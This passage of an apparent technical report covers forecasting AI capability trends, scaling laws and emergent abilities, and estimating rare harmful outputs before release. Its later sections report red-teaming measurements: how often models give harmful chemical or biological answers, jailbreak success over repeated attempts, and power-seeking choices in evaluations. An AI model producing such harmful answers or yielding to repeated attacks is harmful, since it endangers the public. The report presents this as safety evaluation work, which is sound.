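A faster trend at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean the trend has changed for the whole field. In a recent comment in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) separates the ECI by developer. OpenAI accounted for almost all of the 2024 acceleration, and Anthropic's models showed none at that time. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar factor, but the industry's frontier has not sped up twice. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's speedup is the same reasoning-model acceleration, a year later.

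If that is right, the current rate may continue for a while, but there is little reason to expect it to increase. If METR is right about AI assistance, better models should speed up research further. The two accounts lead to similar forecasts for six months ahead but very different ones for three years ahead. The public slope estimates can't distinguish between them, though METR's confidential evidence may well do so.

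Combining data from several developers can also change the slope of a trend when no developer's growth rate has changed. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this in the revenue of AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster, even if each company keeps growing at the same rate. A Chow test on the total would probably show a break.

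According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. That explanation amounts to a one-off shock or a level shift, whereas METR diagnosed a slope change at Anthropic.

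Both can be correct, since the two companies may use AI very differently in their research. But if AI assistance generally has an effect as large as METR suggests, that effect should soon appear at more than one developer. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, so the index may not remain steady.

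### The chance of entering or leaving a fast regime

A break test looks for past changes in the trend, and extending a straight line from the latest break assumes that there will never be another. A Markov-switching forecast, in which progress moves between slow and fast regimes with fixed probabilities, requires the forecaster to specify the probability of another break.

Suppose the AECI gains 15 points a year in the slow regime and 29 in the fast one. The forecaster is 80% sure that the fast regime holds now. Each year, a fast regime has a 25% chance of ending and a slow one has a 20% chance of turning fast. The two growth rates come from AECI estimates, and the other inputs are illustrative.

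| Year | Chance of the fast regime | Expected gain in AECI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 24.0 |
| Second | 55% | 22.7 |
| Third | 50% | 22.1 |

The expected gain over three years is about 69 points, compared with 87 if the fast trend continues and 45 if the old one returns. A bell curve centred on 69 would describe the outcomes badly, because there is a 36% chance of three fast years in a row and a 23% chance of three slow ones. The forecast for the first year already has two separate peaks, at 15 and 29 points.

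The hard part is choosing the switching probabilities. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect the period of rapid growth to end. It attributes that growth in horizons to reinforcement learning, which should slow down once it takes up a sizeable share of training compute. The post expected this slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and the doubling time in METR's November update does not show it yet.

Without such a mechanism, a forecaster can fall back on Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that a break has the same unknown chance every year and that, before any data, every value of that chance is equally likely. After s breaks in n years, the chance of another in the next year is

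(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The answer depends on where the record begins and what counts as a break.

| Record | Breaks counted | Chance of a break in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| ECI since the start of 2023 (about 4 years) | 1 | 33% |
| The same | 2 | 50% |
| Time horizons since 2019 (about 8 years) | 1 | 20% |
| The same | 2 | 30% |

Counting in months hardly changes the result. One break in 48 months gives a 36% chance of at least one more in the next 12. In continuous time, if there have been no breaks so far, the rule becomes Lindy's law.

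These chances are useful mainly because they are far from zero. A forecaster who extends a straight line for three years implicitly assumes no chance of a break, but even the lowest figure in the table, held constant, gives nearly even odds of one in that time. The estimates are very rough. One break in four years is compatible with a yearly chance anywhere from 8% to 66% (a 90% range). Errors in the underlying tests, including any false alarms, also affect the count, and people are most likely to start counting just after they notice a break.

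The problem is worse for a switching model, because it needs separate probabilities for entries and exits. The ECI's fast regime has lasted about two years with no exit, so Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of an exit in the next year, the figure used in the example. The 90% range for that probability is about 2% to 63%. The expected three-year gain is 80 points at the low end of that range and 57 at the high end.

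Laplace's rule also leaves out the size and direction of the next break. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accelerations both roughly doubled the rate, so a two-regime model fitted to them would never forecast a rate five times the old one. If break sizes are independent draws from one distribution, the next break has a one in three chance of being larger than both, whatever the distribution. How much larger depends on the distribution's tail, and we can learn almost nothing about the tail from two observations.

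## Predicting capability from training compute

The forecasts discussed so far extend a trend over time. A developer can also forecast a new model's capability from the amount of computing power (compute) its training will take, which is known in advance and which some regulators use as a trigger for oversight. The developer trains a series of small models, fits a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extends it to the planned size. A scaling law usually forecasts how well a model will predict text, which improves very regularly with compute. It is much harder to forecast from this which tasks the model will be able to do.

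### The loss formula

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 1.9 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 15%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

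L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's finite size and by its finite amount of training. Training takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so the formula shows how to divide a compute budget C between size and data. The N that minimizes loss grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β).

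Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers were making models too large and training them on too little data. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.92 for Chinchilla and 1.97 for Gopher. Chinchilla did perform better, scoring 67.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against Gopher's 60.0%.

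### The Huber function

To fit the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues took z, the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and observed loss, and minimised the total of

Huber(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ · (|z| − δ/2) otherwise

with δ = 0.001. A run within 0.1% of the curve counts by its squared error, as in least squares. Beyond that the penalty grows in a straight line, so a run that misses by 10% pulls on the curve no harder than one that misses by 0.2%. Under least squares it would pull 50 times as hard. In the Student-t fits to release dates, the pull of a very distant point eventually shrinks, but here it stays constant.

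The Huber function limits the influence of outliers without assuming a heavy tail. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) shows that minimising it is equivalent to assuming a noise distribution with a bell-shaped middle and exponential tails, the heaviest tails that still count as thin. With exponential tails, the chance of a result beyond five standard deviations is about 0.04%. That is over a thousand times the chance under a normal distribution, and a quarter of the chance under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. At ten standard deviations, the Student-t chance is almost 600 times the exponential one. A forecaster who uses a Huber fit therefore still has to decide how likely very large forecast errors are.

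### The Chinchilla replication

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the exponent a by refitting the formula to 100 samples, each containing 80% of the data. The middle 80% of the estimates ran from 0.454 to 0.455. That range is very narrow and excludes the estimates of 0.49 and 0.50 from their two other methods.

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the training runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They then refitted the same formula.

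| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406 and 0.339 | 482 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 411 and 0.285 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Exponent a | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Width of 80% interval for a | 0.001 | about 0.05 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla | about 70 | about 20 |

Errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 runs. The interval was too narrow because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber values over the runs instead of adding them up. The averages were so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit. It also stopped early on each of the 100 samples, which left the parameters close to their starting values and made the refits nearly identical. One of the lead authors confirmed this.

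*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check from the published chart and found an interval about 0.045 wide. Because a is still close to 0.5, the main advice that developers should increase model size and data together still holds.

The error matters more for predicting the loss itself. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the published formula gives a loss of 1.79 and the refit gives 1.88. The refit also gives a loss of 1.82 for an ideal predictor, so if the refit is right, no model could reach the loss that the published formula forecasts.

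Besiroglu and colleagues left five outliers out of their main fit, all from runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these runs had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute. Including all five raises β from 0.37 to 0.45 and more than doubles its standard error, even though the Huber function limits their influence. Because they all have so few tokens per parameter, they look more like a sign that the formula doesn't apply at such low ratios than like random shocks.

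### Good fits that disagree

A correct bootstrap interval still depends on the program finding the best fit each time and on that fit being clearly better than the others. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) developed a search that is mathematically guaranteed to find every near-optimal fit. On artificial data, they found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 75.

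They also looked for curves that fit four real data sets at least as well as the one returned by the standard procedure. These curves gave estimates of the compute needed that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the difference came from poor optimisation, because the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. The ranges cover curves that fit well but don't indicate how probable each one is, so they are not confidence intervals.

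Large differences in compute correspond to small differences in loss. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a model with a trillion parameters needs about eight times the compute to lower its loss by 1%, and a 75-fold difference in compute changes the loss by only 1.7%. A small error in the predicted loss can therefore lead to a large error in predicting when a developer will reach it.

The loss forecast is sometimes wrong too. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs with up to 1,024 times the compute of those used to fit it, using the settings that suited the formula best. The average error, converted from Huber units, was about 0.9% on the runs used for fitting and 9% on the larger runs.

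### From loss to task scores

Few people care about the loss for its own sake. To predict a task score (a "downstream" result), researchers usually fit a curve such as

score = a · exp(c · loss) + b

to small models and extend it to lower losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores followed such a curve closely on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, they got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend or improved in a sudden breakthrough.

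The experimental set-up could also change the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's, perhaps partly because the groups used different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one group's scores showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which training data looked better.

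The 39% is not a general success rate, because the tasks are not a random sample and the BoolQ case suggests that some of the failures would disappear with a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. Still, these were well-known tasks and data sets, so before assuming a smooth curve for a new task, a forecaster should check that the small models follow one.

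### Whether abrupt abilities are real

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the small models would miss it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that these jumps in ability often come from how researchers score the answers.

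Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent, the success rate is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power. As per-token accuracy rises from 60% to 80% to 99%, the success rate rises from 0.6% to 11% to 90%. The underlying improvement is gradual, and a per-token score would have shown it early.

This is a strong argument about warning signs but a weaker one about precise forecasts. If a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per token, give or take two points, the success rate on a 50-token answer could range from 3% to 22%. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues don't object to all-or-nothing scoring as such. Such scoring can reflect what users need, since someone who needs working code gets little from code that is 95% correct.

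Some jumps remain even with smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured MMLU performance using accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which measures squared errors in the probabilities. All three improved sharply once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports several continuous measures jumping together, though only in small models.

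### When identical training gives two outcomes

Both sides in this dispute usually plot one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high.

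As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher with one run at each size would probably have seen a sudden breakthrough. However, no model succeeded below a minimum size, and once models passed it, their scores abruptly split into a low cluster and a high one. Both clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured error on a continuous scale.

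An invented example shows the problem for forecasters. Suppose 60% of runs fail and score around 5, with a standard deviation of 3, while 40% succeed and score around 85, with a standard deviation of 5. The mean score is 37 and the overall standard deviation is 39.

| | Normal forecast with the same mean and standard deviation | Actual runs |
|---|---|---|
| Score within 10 points of the mean | 20% | practically never |
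| Score below 0 or above 100 | 23% | practically never |
| Middle 95% | −40 to 114 | two clusters, near 5 and near 85 |

No run scores near the mean, and assuming a heavier tail wouldn't improve the forecast, because a typical successful run scores only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. A useful forecast would give the probability that a run succeeds and its expected score if it does.

If a slightly larger model succeeds 60% of the time, the mean rises smoothly from 37 to 53. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing a jump of about 80 points, a 16% chance of seeing an equally large fall, and a 48% chance of seeing almost no change.

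When success is rare, the same process looks heavy-tailed. If 5% of runs succeed, a typical success is 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, a result that high would occur in about 1 in 110,000 runs, rather than 1 in 20.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models, because nobody trains them 200 times. In the closest test, Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers with 80 different seeds and trained it further. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, some models scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The low scorers had failed to learn the answer format, a much smaller problem than lacking knowledge. A model three times as large learned the format every time. The distribution of pretraining loss across runs had a single peak, so a developer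 who watched only the loss would not know that the runs had split into two groups.

### Breaks beyond the data

Instead of a single power law, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed several joined smoothly together. With one break, their formula is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁·f)

where y is the error and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or training data. The limit that the error approaches is a, and b sets its starting height. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the curve has slope −c₀ before the break and −(c₀ + c₁) after it. The break is at d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. Each further break multiplies the formula by another bracket with three new parameters.

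Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on published scaling data. It gave the best extrapolations on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the next best formula led on 14% and 10%. But in most of their tests, the data used for fitting already included the region around a break, so those tests show that the formula can represent a change in slope that has begun, but not that it can predict one.

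They ran into this limit with four-digit addition. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples, but the formula forecast the rest of the curve accurately only when they included results from training on at least 720 examples. Each point was an average over more than 1,000 runs, so noise was not the main obstacle.

The formula shows why. The table lists how much a coming break lowers the error compared with the old power law, assuming a = 0 and c₁ = 1.

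| Sharpness f | At a tenth of the break point | At half the break point | At twice the break point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradual) | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.01% | 3% | 51% |
| 0.1 (sharp) | practically zero | 0.01% | 50% |

A developer whose largest model is halfway to a gradual break can detect it in advance. If the break is sharp, the developer would have to measure the error to within 0.01% to detect it from the same distance, even though the error is about to fall far below the forecast. In practice, the data don't show whether a sharp break is coming, where it will occur or how large it will be. The forecaster has to estimate its probability from other sources, as with the chance that a trend over time will enter a new regime.

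### How small jumps add up to a smooth loss

The loss can fall smoothly even if every ability appears suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. They also assume that models learn the most useful skills first, and that the share of text that needs the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

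Assume that each piece of text needs only one skill, and that learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. After n skills, the loss that remains to be removed is proportional to the total share of text needing the skills still to come. Adding up those shares gives

remaining loss ∝ n^(−α)

which is a power law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the result is the size term in the Chinchilla formula. The next skill removes only a fraction α/n of the remaining loss. With α = 0.4, that is about 4% after ten skills and 0.04% after a thousand, so the curve soon looks smooth.

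Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law. The evidence from real language models is mixed. Some tokens became predictable suddenly at a particular model size, but most improved at several sizes, which would mean they depend on several skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

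If the theory is even roughly right, a smooth loss curve is little reassurance about rare abilities. Suppose one token in a million depends on a dangerous skill, and learning that skill cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero. The average loss falls by 0.000005, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve.

### What developers can predict now

Downstream prediction has become more reliable in one respect. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the overall record as mixed but highlights a 2025 finding that models with the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they divide text into tokens. This finding is compatible with the reversals that Lourie and colleagues found, because many of those came from comparing models trained on different data.

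A developer who keeps the training data fixed can therefore replace several inputs with one number, the loss. That helps in choosing between designs, but the planned model will have a lower loss than any existing one, so the developer must still guess how ability changes with loss beyond the observed range. If the ability has a threshold at a loss that no model has reached, tests on the small models won't reveal it.

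Outside forecasters are at a disadvantage because developers change their training data between model generations and rarely disclose it. Scaling laws for pretraining also leave out later training. The acceleration in capability in 2024 probably came from reasoning models, which get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would not have predicted the acceleration.

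## Forecasting rare harmful outputs before release

Once a developer has trained a model, the forecasting problem changes from what the model can do to how often it will do something harmful. Developers can test thousands of queries before release, and sometimes a million, but a widely used model answers billions. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% range), or about 3,000 per million queries. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million test queries with no harmful output.

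A small test can reveal more if the developer records how close each query came to producing harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They extrapolate from the test queries that came closest to producing harm to much larger numbers of queries, so the accuracy of the forecast depends on what they assume about the tail.

### From one query to a million

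A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. The elicitation probability p(x) is the chance that one output for query x shows the behaviour in question. For n queries drawn from the same source, Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk:

worst-query risk = the largest of p(x₁), …, p(xₙ)

behaviour frequency = P( p(x) > τ )

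aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ))

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability of producing the behaviour exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance that the model produces at least one harmful output if it answers each query once.

A very small chance of harm per query can become a large one over many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one is 63% on any day and 99.9% over a week.

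Two very different models can have the same aggregate risk. In this invented comparison, both have an average chance of harm of one in a million per query.

| | Every query has a chance of 1 in a million | One query in 10,000 has a chance of 1%, the rest have none |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate risk over a million queries | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Behaviour frequency for τ = 0.5% | zero | 1 in 10,000 |

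The developer of the second model might be able to find and block the dangerous queries, but a test of 1,000 queries has only a 10% chance of including any of them.

### A line through the ten highest scores

All three measures depend on Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches:

P( p(x) ≥ Q(n) ) = 1/n

With 1,000 test queries, a developer can estimate Q(100) directly but has to extrapolate to get Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues first convert each probability to a score,

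ψ = −log(−log p)

which spreads the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.4. They take the ten highest scores, estimate the share of queries S(ψ) that lie above each one, and fit a straight line by least squares:

log S(ψ) = a · ψ + b

The slope a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score to expect once in n queries, which they convert back to a probability:

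ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp( −exp(−ψ(n)) )

If the line holds, each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same proportion. Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability of harmful output of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10^(−4.5) for one query in 10,000, about 0.04% for one in 100,000 and about 0.3% for one in a million. A test can therefore lead to a worrying forecast even if no query in it came close to producing harm.

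A straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail, which is thin and of the Gumbel type (ξ = 0). The power law that Jones and colleagues describe relates −log Q(n) to n, and doesn't mean that the scores have a power-law tail. The case for the Gumbel type is an analogy with scaling laws, in which trying more queries resembles training for longer. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't establish it, and ten scores are too few to test it because they leave a 95% range of about ±0.6 around ξ. If ξ were 0.2, a line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 scores would underestimate the distance between the one-in-100 and one-in-100,000 scores by a factor of 1.7.

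For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores. They call this the log-normal baseline, because −log p is lognormal when the scores are normal. The normal distribution is also of the Gumbel type, so both methods have the same limit, but they use different scores to make the forecast. The table shows how each method would perform with unlimited data, for scores with a standard deviation of 1. The tail line runs through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 scores.

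| True distribution of scores | Actual one-in-100,000 score | Forecast from the tail line | Forecast from the normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.3 |

If the scores are normal, using the tail line causes only a small error, on the side of caution. Using the normal fit when the tail is exponential is far worse, because a score predicted once in 100,000 queries occurs about once in 190.

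### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested both methods on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. They had a model write 100,000 queries per topic, then computed the probability that each of four Claude models would give one particular harmful answer. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a single key word in the answer, which is higher than the probability of the full answer. The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was 10 times too high or too low.

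| Forecast | Tail line | Normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, and one of 2.4 is a factor of 250. The tail line was within a factor of 10 of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, or a factor of 2,500. The forecast errors would then have a long tail too, so a developer who relies on a single forecast should allow for a very large miss.

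The direction of the errors matters more for safety. The tail line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the normal fit did so in 72%. For behaviour frequency, the normal fit was off by a factor of about 4,500, because a moderate underestimate of an extreme score leads to a very large underestimate of how often queries reach it.

The gain comes from fitting the tail itself. For behaviour frequency, it was large even with 100 test queries, where the tail line's error was 0.8 and the normal fit's was 3.3. For worst-query risk, the gain was modest with 100 queries, where the top ten scores are a tenth of the sample. Averaged over all deployment sizes, the tail line's error was 2.0 and the normal fit's was 2.4. With 1,000 queries, these errors fell to 1.3 and 2.3. The extra queries probably helped the tail line because the top ten scores were then further into the tail.

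Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test for power-seeking and similar choices, across 100,000 sets of instructions to the model. On single questions, the tail line had half the error of the normal fit (0.06 compared with 0.12). For summary scores over ten questions, such as the average, the two did about equally well. Averaging tends to make a distribution more normal, which may be why the thin-tailed normal fit was good enough for those scores.

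### Measuring very small probabilities

Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed answer, which a computer can calculate without sampling. But a model could express the same harmful content in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted every answer that contained the key information. The tail line's average error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst deployment query would be as bad as the worst test query. However, 500 answers are too few to measure a probability of one in a million.

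Angell and colleagues attack this problem with importance sampling. They take outputs x₁, …, x_k from a deliberately less safe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and give each one a weight to correct for the difference:

estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · [ chance of xᵢ under the real model / chance of xᵢ under the unsafe version ]

Here h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 10% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and that each of these is 1,000 times less likely under the real model. Out of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would produce no harmful outputs 95% of the time.

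The weights can have heavy tails too. If the unsafe version rarely produces an answer that the real model gives more often, that answer has a huge weight but may never appear in the sample. The estimate is then too low. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the unsafe version as close to the real model as they can while still getting harmful answers. Using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from direct sampling on five open models.

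Their check is less reliable for low probabilities because it used 10,000 direct samples per query, enough to measure a one-in-1,000 chance only to within about a factor of 2. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low for anyone to confirm by direct sampling. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which developers have but outside testers of commercial models usually don't.

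Direct sampling shows that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to each of five models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

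Angell and colleagues then forecast the risk from unseen queries with the formula

P(worst of n queries exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk of τ or less. They had 7,725 rewordings of the requests, used 30% as the test set and predicted the other 70% accurately. This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves, because a random split can put rewordings of one request on both sides. The formula also takes F straight from the test data, with no assumption about the tail, so it can't forecast anything worse than the worst test query. If no test query exceeds 5%, F(5%) is 1 and the forecast chance of a query above 5% is zero, however many people use the model. The two methods fit together well, since importance sampling can supply the accurate probabilities that the tail line needs.

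For models that testers can only query, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, they find the worst tenth of responses, search among similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and multiply the shares. Three steps reach a one-in-1,000 event. They applied this method to excessively long and repetitive responses and got estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

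### Repeated attempts and power laws

An attacker can try the same request many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But when researchers averaged over many requests, the share still unsuccessful after k attempts fell more slowly, as a power of k. The same pattern appeared when models repeatedly attempted mathematics problems.

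Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of p across requests. If the density of p near zero is approximately C · p^(b−1), then for large k

−log(average success rate) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this kind of pile-up near zero. Each request still gives way exponentially fast. After many attempts, though, nearly all the remaining failures come from a few very resistant requests.

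If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. A forecaster who assumed that every request had the average p of 50% would predict a failure rate of 0.1% after ten attempts. Ignoring the spread therefore makes attackers look more successful than they are, and makes the model look more capable at mathematics problems than it is.

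Schaeffer and colleagues call the distribution of p heavy-tailed, although p can't exceed 1. In this report's terms, the heavy-tailed quantity is 1/p, the average number of attempts a request takes to succeed. It has a Pareto tail with index b, so its mean across requests is infinite when b is 1 or less. With b = 0.5, halving the remaining failures takes four times as many attempts.

Llama 3 8B was an exception. It complied with all 159 harmful requests within the available attempts, so it had no group of very resistant requests, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law as attempts increased. A forecaster can check for such a group before assuming a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues do this by fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates. They treat a request with no observed success as having a rate between 0 and 1/n, where n is the number of samples. On simulated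 data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of a line fitted to the average success rates.

These results concern the opposite end of the distribution from the research on tails. Long-run success over a fixed set of requests depends on the requests a model resists best, while worst-query risk depends on those to which it is most vulnerable.

### How far ten points can go

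The tail line is fitted to ten scores, and a small error in its slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended. In the earlier example, the exponent shrank by 25% with each tenfold increase in queries. If the true figure is 20%, the one-in-100,000 forecast falls from 0.04% to 0.014%, and at 30% it rises to 0.11%.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) calculated the forecast error when the tail really is exponential. With 44 test queries and 891 deployment queries, the average forecast equals the top score expected from about 2.7 times as many deployment queries. The typical (root-mean-square) error is equivalent to getting the number of queries wrong by a factor of 25, even though the deployment set is only 20 times the size of the test set. Part of this error comes from the unavoidable randomness of the single worst query. On average,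 the forecast overestimates risk, which fits the finding that the tail line underestimated it in only a third of cases. Schwarzer and Niekum derived corrections that remove this bias, but most of the noise remains.

The forecast can also be too low, either because the tail is heavier than exponential or because the test misses a rare kind of query. If a dangerous kind makes up one query in 100,000, a test of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about ten. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary queries, and so would a more flexible tail model fitted to the same scores.

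Schwarzer and Niekum found the same problem with real queries. They took user messages labelled as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose training the model so that its worst scores fall on the forecast line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and also lowered the highest risks. But training a model on a risk score may make that score a worse measure of real risk, so developers still need to check the result with other tests.

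Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets, but they expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic chart. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude from a line fitted to ten points that span only one order of magnitude.

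### When deployment differs from the test

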